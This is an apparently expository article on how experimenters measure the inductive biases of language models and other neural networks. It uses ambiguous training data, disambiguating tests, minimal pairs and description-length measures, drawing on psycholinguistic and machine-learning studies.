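# Testing the inductive bias of language models with ambiguous training data

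## Why a model's preferences show only when its training data leaves a choice

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It learns those probabilities from text, but it must also handle sentences that the text never contained. How it handles them depends partly on the text and partly on the model's inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same training data. Machine learning researchers study it to predict how a model will behave beyond its training examples. Linguists study it because of an old dispute about what a child must bring to language learning.

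*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates the idea with a made-up word. Someone shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner that favours shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and a learner that favours colour will conclude that it means "blue object". Both will call any blue triangle a blick, so more blue triangles won't distinguish them. A red triangle will, because only the first learner will call it a blick. Testing a blue square as well helps identify other rules a learner might have adopted, since a learner that settled on "any coloured shape" will accept both objects and one that settled on "blue triangle" will reject both.

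"Triangle" and "blue object" are rival rules, meaning generalisations that agree on the training data but disagree on some new inputs. The blue triangle is ambiguous data because every rival rule fits it. The red triangle is a disambiguating example, an input on which the rival rules give different answers. An experimenter needs both ambiguous training data and a disambiguating test example to observe an inductive bias.

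The word "learner" covers everything in place before the training under study begins: the architecture, the training method and any earlier training. Earlier training matters a great deal for current language models, which nearly always go through pretraining, a long first round of training on general text, before they are trained on a particular task. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that pretraining can give a network entirely different inductive biases from a network trained from scratch. An inductive bias in this sense need not be innate, since a model can acquire one during pretraining and carry it into the next task.

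### Many rules fit any finite data set

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980. As Gordon and desJardins quote it, bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency" with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins widen the term to include consistency with the examples. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful for experiments because it separates the learner's contribution from the data's.

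Every learner needs some basis for choosing among the rules that fit its training data. Suppose a learner has to sort a set of sentences into two classes, and its training data covers all but ten of them. Each of the ten could belong to either class, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules fit the training data perfectly and differ only on those ten. For any one of the ten, half of the rules assign it to the first class and half to the second, so a learner with no preference among the rules would have no grounds for a guess.

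The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before some future date and find green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds dug up after that date. Griffiths and colleagues give a more modest example, in which learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One learner might treat the digits as numbers in sequence and propose "3,4 -> 5". Another might propose "3,4 -> 3", which reuses more of the original characters.

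Researchers usually grade a trained model on held-back examples of the same kind as its training data. If the training data is ambiguous, so are the held-back examples, and a model can get every one of them right with either rule, so its score reveals little about its bias. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule, which refers to the phrase structure of the sentence, and a surface rule, which refers only to such things as word identity, position, length or counts. Three types of network, all with the same mechanism for looking back at the input words, reached a median accuracy of 100% on held-back examples. On disambiguating sentences, the median share of answers that began with the word required by the hierarchical rule was 64% for one type, 17% for another and 1% for the third.

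### Prior odds and the weight of evidence

Probability theory gives a compact way to separate what the data contributes from what the learner contributes. Let A and B be two rival rules and D the training data. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how strongly the learner favours A over B after training. The last term is the prior odds, or how strongly it favoured A over B before training. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the training data is if A is the true rule with how probable it is if B is. When this ratio is 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, so the learner's behaviour after training reflects only its prior preference. Otherwise, its behaviour reflects both that preference and the evidence in the training data.

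Suppose a learner in the blick case favours the shape rule over the colour rule by 3 to 1. Both rules give a blue triangle the label "blick" with the same probability, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many blue triangles the learner sees. Red triangles labelled "blick" do change the odds. If the learner allows for one wrong label in a hundred, a red triangle has a probability of 0.99 of carrying the label under the shape rule and 0.01 under the colour rule, so each one multiplies the odds for shape by 99. Three of them multiply the odds by 970,299, which would turn a 1,000 to 1 preference for colour into a preference of about 970 to 1 for shape. A test that then shows the learner using the shape rule has measured learning from evidence. That is often worth measuring, but learners with opposite initial biases would pass the test equally well.

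The formula is an idealisation. A neural network does not store a list of rules and their odds, and its training does not carry out this calculation. The prior stands for the combined effect of architecture, starting weights, training procedure and earlier training. The formula is still useful for checking an experiment's design, because it makes easily overlooked evidence easier to notice.

Experimenters most easily overlook the evidence in what the training data leaves out. Suppose rule A allows 10 strings, rule B allows those 10 and 90 others, and under each rule all the permitted strings are equally likely. Both rules permit a training set of five strings drawn from the shared 10, but the data favours A. Each string has a probability of 1/10 under A and 1/100 under B, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of A by 10, and the five together multiply them by 100,000. If B were the true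 rule, at least one of the other 90 strings would almost certainly have appeared.

Natural language offers many such pairs of rules. One example is "adjectives come before the noun" and "adjectives come before or after the noun". A text in which every adjective precedes its noun fits both. But if the second rule implies an even split between the two positions, 20 such phrases favour the first rule by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence, meaning that the learner is never corrected, but a form that should have appeared does not.

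Training a language model to predict text favours the same inference. For each string, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that string. The penalty is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 per string if the model spreads its probability evenly over B's 100 strings, and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 if it spreads it evenly over A's 10. Every training string therefore pushes the model towards the narrower rule, so if the model later rejects the other 90 strings, an experimenter cannot attribute that to a bias for narrow rules. It would be more informative if the model accepted the 90 strings, because it would have kept to the broader rule against the evidence, and its bias for that rule would have to be at least strong enough to offset the likelihood ratio.

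The difficulty is much smaller for classifiers. A classifier's training penalty depends only on the probability it assigns to the label given the sentence, so it isn't penalized for misjudging how common the sentence is. If two rules assign the same label to every training sentence, with the same certainty, each example contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the likelihood ratio, which stays at 1 however large the training set grows. The same holds when the task is to transform one sentence into another and both rules produce the same output, as in the question-forming task of McCoy and colleagues. In practice, however, if a network makes frequent errors in detecting the feature behind one rule, that rule will fit the labels less well than its rival, even though the two fit equally in theory.

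### From Chomsky's argument to the laboratory

The experimental design grew out of an argument about how children learn language. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, trace the argument to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1955 work, where he observed that a learner with limited experience acquires a system that goes far beyond that experience. The best-known form of the argument, which McCoy and colleagues set out for English questions, rests on two empirical claims: children rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish a hierarchical rule from a surface rule, yet they all learn the hierarchical one. Chomsky concluded that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on hierarchy.

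In terms of the odds formula, Chomsky treated the likelihood ratio as close to 1 and inferred the prior from the outcome. The inference is sound if the ratio is close to 1, but that is hard to establish, because nobody controls what a child hears and linguists have argued for decades over how often the decisive sentences occur. Even if a child never heard one, the remaining speech might still favour one rule indirectly, as the 10 strings favoured rule A.

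Experimenters can avoid the first of these problems by inventing the language, which lets them control precisely what learners are exposed to (Culbertson and Schuler, 2019). Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, developed this into a general approach called the "poverty of the stimulus method", in which the experimenter deliberately withholds the crucial information and then tests the learner on it. Wilson observed that there can be no disagreement about how impoverished the input is in an experiment, as there can be about a child's input.

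In many languages, "k" becomes "ch" and hard "g" becomes "j" before certain vowels. Languages that make this change before the vowel in "cape" generally also make it before the vowel in "keep", but the reverse isn't true. Wilson taught 22 students a spoken word game that used this change in nonsense words. Half heard the change only before the "keep" vowel, and half only before the "cape" vowel. Neither group heard "k" or "g" before the other group's vowel. After about four minutes of examples and a short break, the students had to respond to new words containing both vowels.

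Learners trained on the "keep" vowel made the change in 48% of words with that vowel and in about 14% of words with the "cape" vowel. Those trained on the "cape" vowel made it in 34% of words with either vowel. So the change spread from "cape" to "keep" but hardly at all in the other direction. Neither group's examples showed whether the change applied to the other vowel, so the asymmetry must have come from the learners. Wilson also built two computational models of the task, one with a prior favouring changes between similar-sounding consonants and one without. For the group trained on "cape", the model with the prior accounted for 58% of the variation in the critical responses, and the model without it accounted for 16%.

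The students trained on "cape" also made the change in about 27% of words with the vowel of "cop", although their examples had included six such words in which the consonant stayed the same. Some of their apparent generalization from one front vowel to another may therefore have been a looser habit of changing "k" and "g" anywhere. Wilson's biased model did predict some spread to this third vowel, but groups of 11 people are too small to show how much of the effect was specific to "keep".

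In *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*, Culbertson and Adger (2014) ran a version of this test on syntax, the subject of Chomsky's original argument. They taught English speakers an altered English in which the modifier follows the noun, so "green car" becomes "car green" and "this car" becomes "car this". Training included only phrases with one modifier, which left open how to order two. They then tested the learners on the equivalent of "this green car". A learner who keeps the modifiers in their English order will choose "car this green", while one who keeps the English grouping, in which "green" combines with "car" first and "this" applies to the result, will choose "car green this".

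Participants overwhelmingly chose "car green this", and they did the same with numerals. This choice went against a word sequence they had met all their lives, so it is hard to explain by the frequency of word strings in English. Martin, Ratitamkul and Abels, in *Cross-linguistic evidence for cognitive universals in the noun phrase*, found the same preference among 104 students in Edinburgh, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. They cautioned that English speakers could have learned the grouping from English. The experiment therefore shows a bias in adults who already have a complete native language, whatever the origin of that bias.

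It later emerged that participants could have followed a third rule. The experiment had shown them the English phrase in writing, and reversing the words of "this green car" also gives "car green this". This rule fitted the training phrases perfectly and predicted the same test answers as the grouping rule. In *Do learners' word order preferences reflect hierarchical language structure?*, Martin, Abels and colleagues (2019) re-examined the strategies that participants in the original study had reported and found that 47 of 89 described some form of flipping. They then ran new experiments with pictures and invented words, so that participants had no English phrase to reverse. With only one noun in the language, the preference disappeared, possibly because some participants had not recognised the noun as a noun. With three nouns, two separate experiments found the preference for phrases that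 combined an adjective with a demonstrative such as "this", but neither found any preference for an adjective with a numeral. The original finding therefore applies more narrowly than the first report suggested, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

### Getting a choice out of a language model

The method needs little change to work on machines when the task is classification. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed Wilson's design but replaced the student with a pretrained language model. They trained it to sort sentences into two classes that differed in both a grammatical property and a superficial one, such as whether "the" came before "a". Then they tested it on sentences in which the two properties pointed to opposite classes, so each label the model gave was evidence for one rule over the other.

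A model trained only to predict text gives no labels, so experimenters read its choice from the probabilities it assigns. Their usual tool is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test:

- The labels on the bottle are old.
- The labels on the bottle is old.

The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The product of these is the probability of the sentence, calculated in practice by adding logarithms. The model passes the item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total, and random guessing would pass half of all items. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the comparison depends only on the verb and whatever follows it. This is the method's main advantage, because a rare noun before the verb, such as "bottle", lowers both totals by the same amount.

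Comparing the two sentences does not cancel out the effect of the verb itself. "Is" occurs more often than "are" in English, and a model that generally favours "is" would pass every item in which "is" is correct. A difference between test items other than the intended one is a confound if it could produce the same result. Including the mirror image, "The label on the bottles is old", alongside the first pair partly fixes this, because a model that always favours the same verb then scores 50%.

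Minimal pairs can also test which of two rules a model follows. Suppose one rule makes the verb agree with the subject of the sentence, and another makes it agree with the nearest noun. Both rules require "is" in "The label on the bottle is old", so that sentence is ambiguous. In "The labels on the bottle are old", the subject rule requires "are" and the nearest-noun rule requires "is". Ordinary English text contains plenty of sentences of this second kind, so a model that passes the test after training on such text may have learned the subject rule from them. To test for a bias, an experimenter has to remove those sentences from the training text. Both rules predict the same verb in the sentences that remain, so the likelihood ratio for the choice of verb is again 1.

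Even then, a model may pass only because the right verb often follows the last few words. Researchers check for this with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a small, fixed number of preceding words (two for a trigram model). To estimate the probability of "are" after "the bottle", a trigram model divides the number of times "the bottle are" occurs in the training text by the number of times "the bottle" occurs. For sequences that never occur, most versions fall back on shorter ones. A trigram model will almost certainly prefer "the bottle is" and fail the item above, because "labels" is outside its two-word window, but it will pass on "The labels are old". If a trigram model does as well as a neural network on a whole set of minimal pairs, the network's score on that set is not evidence that it uses anything beyond local word frequency.

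A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, so it could also pass the harder item if its training text contained "labels on the bottle are". Even if an n-gram model fails the item, a network that passes may not have learned about subjects. It could be making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, which also gives "are" in "The labels on the bottle are old". A sentence such as "Beside the bottle the labels are old" distinguishes that rule from the hierarchical one, because its first noun is singular and its subject is plural.

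## Choosing the rival rules and writing the training and test data

"Make the verb agree with the first noun" is an easy rule to overlook, because nobody would propose it as a rule of English. Much of the work of designing a test consists of finding such rules before training begins. The steps are:

1. State each rival rule so exactly that a person could apply it to any input and get one answer.
2. List every other simple rule that fits the planned training data, however implausible it seems.
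3. Keep only training examples on which the rival rules agree.
4. Test on inputs on which they differ, with at least one such input for every pair of rules.

The list from step 2 may include rules that don't interest the experimenter. The experimenter can either treat such a rule as another rival and add test items that separate it from the rest, or eliminate it with training examples that contradict it but still fit the rules of interest.

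### Two rules for forming English questions

The question-forming task of McCoy and colleagues shows how the steps work in practice. English forms a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "doesn't", to the front of the sentence. The two rival rules differ over which auxiliary moves:

- **Move-main** (hierarchical): move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb.
- **Move-first** (surface): move the first auxiliary in the sentence.

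Move-main and move-first both turn "The newts do see my yak" into "Do the newts see my yak?" They differ on "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", because the relative clause "who don't fly" puts another auxiliary before the main one. Move-main gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and move-first gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?"

McCoy and colleagues generated their sentences from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. Each input ended in a code word that told the network either to copy the sentence or to turn it into a question. Crossing the two instructions with three sentence types gives six combinations, and the training data included five of them:

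| Sentence type | Example | Copy | Form a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | the newts do see my yak by the zebra | training | training |
| Relative clause on the object | the newts do see my yak who does fly | training | training |
| Relative clause on the subject | the newts who don't fly do see my yak | training | test only |

The copying examples give the network practice with relative clauses on the subject. Without them, the network might give a wrong answer on the test only because the sentence type was unfamiliar.

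The training questions with a relative clause on the object exclude an unwanted rule, "move the last auxiliary". In the example test sentence, the main auxiliary is also the last one, so a network with this rule would seem to have learned move-main. The training data contradicts the rule with sentences like "the newts do see my yak who does fly", where it would move "does" instead of "do". *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), which tested networks trained on speech to children, acknowledges in a footnote that a network could have passed one of its tests with a last-auxiliary rule. The networks failed that test, so this flaw did not affect the result.

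Other surface rules are harder to exclude. "Move the first auxiliary that does not come straight after 'who' or 'that'" fits every training question and also moves the right auxiliary in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". It fails on "the newts that the yaks don't see do fly", because the first auxiliary, "don't", comes straight after a noun. To rule it out, an experimenter would need to score sentences of this second form separately.

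McCoy and colleagues also left two groups of sentences out of the test. In the first, both auxiliaries are the same word, so the question begins with that word under either rule. In the second, one auxiliary is singular and the other plural, so a network can find the right one without identifying the main verb. Given "the newts that my yak doesn't see do fly", for instance, a network could correctly begin the question with "do" by picking the auxiliary that matches the plural "newts". The remaining test sentences have two different auxiliaries that match in number, such as "do" and "don't".

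### What the first word of the answer shows

McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each output, which is enough to distinguish the two rules. Most networks cut sentences short or confused similar words, so they rarely produced the exact question that either rule required. In most designs, over 98% of the outputs began with one of the two auxiliaries in the input, so a low score meant that the network was following move-first rather than producing nonsense.

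Moving an auxiliary means adding it at the front and deleting it from its old position. A network can do one correctly and not the other, so the first word alone doesn't show what happened to the rest of the sentence. *How poor is the stimulus?* therefore gave networks six versions of each question to choose from. Each version began with either the first or the main auxiliary, and deleted the first, the main or neither. For sentences like "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the networks most often preferred questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which add the first auxiliary at the front but delete the main one. This pattern follows neither move-first nor move-main, so offering only the questions those two rules produce would have hidden it.

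The same work found rules tied to particular words. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually began the question with the same word, whether it was the first auxiliary or the main one. Such a network would score about 50% on a balanced test of move-main against move-first. A score near 50% can therefore come from either a weak preference between those two rules or consistent use of a third rule that the experimenters didn't list.

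### Nine designs, a hundred runs each

McCoy and colleagues used pairs of networks. An encoder reads the input one word at a time and updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, after each word. A decoder then produces the output word by word. The researchers compared three ways of updating the hidden state: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). The GRU and LSTM have gates, which control how much old information the network keeps.

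They also varied attention, a mechanism that gives the decoder access to the encoder's state at every input word. Some networks had no attention, some had location-based attention, which chooses among these states without using their contents, and others had content-based attention, which uses the contents.

They trained each of the nine combinations 100 times on the same 100,000 examples, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The table gives the median share of 10,000 test questions that began with the main auxiliary.

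| | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | did not learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With location-based attention, the GRU mostly followed move-main and the LSTM almost always followed move-first, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. The LSTM got 98% of ordinary held-back sentences exactly right and the GRU only 77%, but performance on the training task does not explain the gap in any simple way. The effect of each type of attention also varied with the network. Replacing location-based attention with content-based attention lowered the GRU's score from 0.78 to 0.17 but raised the SRN's from 0.43 to 0.64.

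McCoy and colleagues suspected that part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM came from counting. The LSTM updates its memory, c, at each word as follows:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

The gates f and i take values between 0 and 1, and the new information g lies between −1 and 1. If all three are close to 1, c grows by about 1 with every word, so the network has a running count of its position in the sentence. Such a count could make a rule about linear order easier to learn. The GRU's corresponding update is

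hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)h̃ₜ

Here the two weights always add up to 1, so the new state h is a weighted average of the old state and the new information h̃. This keeps h between −1 and 1, which McCoy and colleagues call squashing.

To test the idea, they added squashing to an LSTM by dividing each of its gates by their sum, and removed it from a GRU by replacing 1 − z with an independent gate. The LSTM's score rose from 0.05 to 0.43 and the GRU's fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Both scores moved in the predicted direction, but the altered GRU still scored far above the standard LSTM, so squashing can account for only part of the difference. The altered GRU also got 99% of held-back sentences right instead of 77%, which suggests the change affected more than its ability to count.

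The random seed alone could reverse a result. Scores for the SRN with content-based attention ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, so an experimenter who trained it once might have reported a strong preference for either rule. Taking the median of 100 runs guards against this, but it can also hide how the runs divide. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 79 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a version of the question task. The runs formed two clusters, one following the surface rule and the other the hierarchical rule. An average score would have fallen halfway between the clusters, where there were few runs.

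### Why a second task changed the conclusion

On the question task alone, the GRU with location-based attention and the SRN with content-based attention seemed to have a bias toward hierarchical rules, but their preference for move-main could have had other causes, such as common word sequences in the training questions. A general hierarchical bias should also affect other tasks, so McCoy and colleagues added one they called tense reinflection.

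In this task, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present tense. English past-tense verbs such as "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network must choose between "swims" and "swim". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the surface rule makes it agree with the most recent noun. Both rules turn "my yak swam" into "my yak swims". For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims" and the surface rule gives "swim". The score was the share of test sentences with the correct main verb.

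The two apparently hierarchical designs both had a median of 0.00, and no other network that processed the sentence as a plain sequence scored above 0.05. Only one design scored high on both tasks, with 0.99 for questions and 0.94 for tense. It received the correct grammatical tree of every sentence and used it to organise its computations. McCoy and colleagues concluded that none of the sequential networks had a general hierarchical bias, but they did not settle what had produced the preference for move-main.

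The network may still have a weak bias towards hierarchy, despite the result of the second task. Each task compares one hierarchical rule with one surface rule, and "agree with the most recent noun" may be easier to learn than "move the first auxiliary". A weak hierarchical bias could then show up on questions but not on tense. The result does exclude a bias strong enough to decide both tasks, which the question results alone had seemed to show.

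A further experiment showed that training data can easily contain evidence its designers did not intend. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU without attention on both tasks at once. The tense reinflection data remained ambiguous, but the question data included examples that required move-main. When the tense sentences also used auxiliaries, as in "my zebras by the yak do read", the score on tense reinflection rose from 0.04 to 0.99. The network seemed to have applied a hierarchical principle from questions to tense.

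McCoy and colleagues favoured a less interesting explanation. The copying examples in the question task already contained sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read". These fit both question rules because the network only has to copy them, but they are also direct evidence that "do" agrees with "zebras" and not with "yak". Examples that are ambiguous for one task can rule out one of the rival rules for another, so an experimenter who combines two data sets has to check every example against the rules for both tasks.

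### A rule that nobody had listed

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, aimed for a test with very few confounds and reduced the choice between hierarchical and surface rules to four training examples:

- aaaaaaaaa → a
- aaaabaaaa → b
- bbbbbbbbb → b
- bbbbabbbb → a

The hierarchical rule pairs off the symbols from the outside inwards and outputs the one left in the middle. The surface rule outputs the fifth symbol. For the test, Kharitonov and Chaabouni changed the length of the strings but kept the differing symbol in the middle, as in "aabaa", so it was no longer always fifth.

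Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each type of network 100 times. Of the transformers, 69% gave the middle symbol for every test string, and none always gave the fifth. All of the convolutional networks, which process short stretches of neighbouring symbols, gave the fifth symbol for every test string. Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that transformers have a hierarchical bias. On English sentences, by contrast, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a consistent preference for surface rules, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) later described behaviour that varied from run to run.

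Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed a third rule that fits all four examples: output whichever symbol occurs less often. (If the string has only one symbol, output that.) This is a surface rule, because it depends only on counts. The three rules make these predictions:

| Rule | aabaa | abaaa |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: output the middle symbol | b | a |
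| Linear: output the fifth symbol | a | a |
| Counting: output the rarer symbol | b | b |

In the original test, the odd symbol was always in the middle, as in "aabaa", so the hierarchical and counting rules always gave the same answer. The string "abaaa" separates them, but the hierarchical and linear rules agree on it. No single string can separate all three rules, because there are only two possible answers, so the experimenter has to look at combinations of answers. For example, only the hierarchical rule gives "b" for "aabaa" and "a" for "abaaa". A string such as "aaaab" provides a further check, since the hierarchical rule gives "a" and the other two give "b".

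Wilson and Frank trained the same types of network with the same settings and tested them on strings with the odd symbol in any position. This time, 79% of the transformer runs followed the counting rule on every string, and none followed the hierarchical rule on every string. Of the convolutional runs, 84% still followed the fifth-symbol rule on every string. The original figure of 69% was measured correctly, but most of the transformers it described had probably followed the counting rule.

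Wilson and Frank then tried to get transformers to learn the hierarchical rule by using richer training data. They used 40 strings of 3 to 11 symbols, which eliminated the fifth-symbol rule, but every transformer run followed the counting rule. When they made short strings more common than long ones, as a process that builds strings by repeated nesting would, 95% of runs still followed the counting rule.

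Finally, they added brackets to mark the structure, so that "babab" became "[b[a[b]a]b]". Now 74% of the convolutional networks trained on the first set of strings, and 55% of those trained on the second, consistently gave the middle symbol. But a reviewer pointed out that the brackets had created another surface rule, "output the symbol with '[' just before it and ']' just after it". The convolutional networks may have learned that rule instead.

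Even a complete list of the rules that fit the training data may not include the one a network uses on new inputs. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training data fitted both a rule that accepts any string with equal numbers of "(" and ")" and a rule that also requires the parentheses to nest properly. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each but did not nest properly.

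Most of the networks followed one of these rules to some degree, but a small group accepted any test string that began with "(" and rejected any that began with ")". This rule misclassifies half of the negative training examples, so checking candidate rules against the training data would have ruled it out. Yet the same networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary held-back strings, so they must have used the rule only on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found it by plotting every network's answers to the individual test strings and looking for clusters.

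### Perfect runs and agreeing items

Kharitonov and Chaabouni scored their networks by the share of runs that followed a rule on every test item. The measure is easy to understand, and a high value is strong evidence for the rule over any rival that the test can distinguish from it. A low value is harder to interpret, because a run that breaks the rule once counts the same as a run that never follows it.

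Wilson and Frank also reported, for each run, the share of items on which the model agreed with a given rule. None of their LSTMs agreed perfectly with any of the three rules, but perfect agreement was too strict a measure to show that the LSTMs leaned toward the hierarchical rule over the linear one. On strings that separated those two rules, the median LSTM gave the hierarchical answer 87.5% of the time without attention and 75% with it.

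Perfect agreement also depends on the number of test items, and this distorted another experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni. They taught networks 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol, and a modifier that meant "thrice". During training, the modifier appeared with only 6, 24 or 36 of the symbols, and the test used the remaining 34, 16 or 4. A network that had learned the composition rule would give the right output three times, while one that relied on what they called memorization would ignore the modifier and give it once.

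The share of convolutional networks in perfect agreement with the composition rule rose from 0% after 6 training examples with the modifier to 13% after 24 and 75% after 36. The added examples may have strengthened the bias less than these figures suggest, because each symbol added to the training set was removed from the test set, which shrank from 34 items to 16 and then to 4.

The effect of this is easy to calculate. Suppose that a network follows the composition rule on 90% of items, independently and regardless of its training. Its chance of a perfect run on n items is 0.9ⁿ:

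| Training examples with "thrice" | Test items | Chance of a perfect run at 90% per item | Reported share of perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 3% | 0% |
| 24 | 16 | 19% | 13% |
| 36 | 4 | 66% | 75% |

A network whose behaviour never changed could have produced almost the same figures. Wilson and Frank removed this confound by using 100 symbols and always testing on the same ones, numbered 50 to 100. Only 3 of the 300 convolutional networks then gave the same type of answer throughout, and just one of those followed the composition rule. Perfect runs probably became much rarer because the test was longer. Even a network that is right on 90% of items would have less than a 1% chance of getting them all right.

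The share of items was more informative. As the number of training examples with "thrice" grew, three copies of the right symbol became the convolutional networks' most common answer. The trend Kharitonov and Chaabouni reported was therefore real, although the shrinking test set had probably exaggerated it.

Wilson and Frank also sorted the answers into 22 types instead of two. The LSTMs often gave three copies of a wrong symbol, or the right symbol followed by two copies of a wrong one. Transformers trained on 24 or 36 examples gave three copies of a wrong symbol about as often as they gave the right symbol once. These networks had apparently learned that "thrice" calls for three symbols but not which symbols to use, a result that fits neither composition nor memorization.

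### Description length

The third measure, description length, detects preferences too weak to produce perfect runs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni based it on the idea that a learner is biased towards a rule if it can easily predict that rule's answers.

Imagine a sender who knows all the outputs and a receiver who knows only the inputs. They have identical untrained networks and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. The sender first transmits the outputs for the ambiguous training examples, and both train their networks on them. Then the sender transmits the answers that rule A gives for the test inputs, one at a time. If the network assigns probability p to an answer, an efficient code can transmit it at a cost of −ln p, so expected answers are cheap and surprising ones are expensive. After each answer, both people retrain their networks with the new example included. The total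 cost is

L(A) = −Σₜ ln pₜ₋₁(A(xₜ) | xₜ)

where A(xₜ) is rule A's answer for test input xₜ, and pₜ₋₁ is the probability from a network trained on everything sent before it. The experimenter repeats the calculation with rule B's answers, and the rule with the lower total is the one the learner favours. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Nobody actually sends a message, since the experimenter needs only the probabilities.

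Suppose that after the ambiguous training a network assigns a probability of 0.8 to rule A's first answer and 0.2 to rule B's. The log losses are 0.22 and 1.61 nats. If retraining on A's first answer raises the probability of A's second answer to 0.95, that answer adds 0.05 nats. If retraining on B's first answer raises the probability of B's second answer to 0.6, that answer adds 0.51 nats. The total losses are 0.27 nats for A and 2.12 for B.

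On the middle-symbol task, only 5% of LSTMs without attention agreed perfectly with the hierarchical rule. But their description lengths were 31.04 nats for the hierarchical rule and 61.84 for the linear one, a clear preference for the hierarchical rule that the count of perfect runs barely reflected. For transformers, the description lengths were 4.84 and 35.04 nats.

Description length would not have revealed the counting rule, however, because no scoring method can distinguish two rules that agree on every test item. The counting rule gives the same answers as the hierarchical rule on the original test strings, so its description length for transformers would also have been 4.84.

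The measure also reflects both the network's preference after ambiguous training and how fast it learns each rule from evidence. The number of bits needed to encode the first answer depends only on the preference. Training on that answer makes the network's data unambiguous, so the bits needed for later answers depend partly on learning speed. A network that was evenly split at first, but needed one example to learn rule A and ten to learn rule B, would have a shorter description length for A. Kharitonov and Chaabouni regard this sensitivity to speed as an advantage. An experimenter who wants to measure only the initial preference can encode all the test answers in one block, with no retraining in between.

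This scheme is called prequential coding. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that it uses every bit to encode the answers and none to encode the network's weights. A short description length therefore means that the network predicts a rule's answers well or learns them quickly, but it doesn't directly measure how much space the rule takes up inside the network.

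There is some evidence that description length can predict which rule a network will adopt. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark, and these cues differed in complexity and reliability. Marty and colleagues assumed that a network trained on N examples would favour the cue with the lowest total cost:

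total cost = description length + N × average prediction cost per example

One study estimated the description length of each cue from separate networks, trained on data in which only that cue was informative. Networks should rely on a simple but unreliable cue when they have few training examples, and on a complex but reliable one when they have many. The predicted training-set sizes at which networks would switch cues correlated with the observed sizes at 0.976. The task used images, so the result may not carry over to language.

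The formula also shows that even a small difference in fit to the training data can outweigh a bias. Suppose rule A takes 200 more bits to describe than rule B, but predicts each training example 0.01 bits better. The better fit makes up for the longer description after 20,000 examples. With the 100,000 examples that McCoy and colleagues used, rule A would be ahead by 800 bits, and the experimenter would mistake a small flaw in the data for a strong bias. Training the same network on each rule separately can help expose such a flaw by showing whether the network can apply both rules equally accurately.

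## Checking that the model could learn either rule, and measuring how strongly it prefers one

Training a network on each rule separately also shows whether it could have followed either one. In the blick example, a learner that cannot tell red from blue will call every triangle a blick, just like a learner that sees colours and ignores them. But the first learner's behaviour would probably change once it learned to tell the colours apart.

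The same thing can happen when a language model fails to detect the grammatical property that one of the rules depends on. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to sort sentences into two classes. In one task they considered, the sentences in one class each contained a pair of antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog". Even when nothing else distinguished the classes, only one of the models could learn to recognise antonyms, so they dropped the task. If they had kept it and added a surface cue, the other models would have seemed to prefer the cue, whatever it was.

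### Where to put the ambiguity in a pretrained model

The question-forming networks of McCoy and colleagues started from random weights, so the experimenters controlled everything the networks learned from. Nobody has that control over an existing pretrained model. Its training text may contain trillions of words, and for any common construction it almost certainly includes examples that show which rule is correct. An experimenter can filter the text and pretrain a new model, which is expensive, or can treat the pretraining as part of the learner and make the training data for a later task ambiguous.

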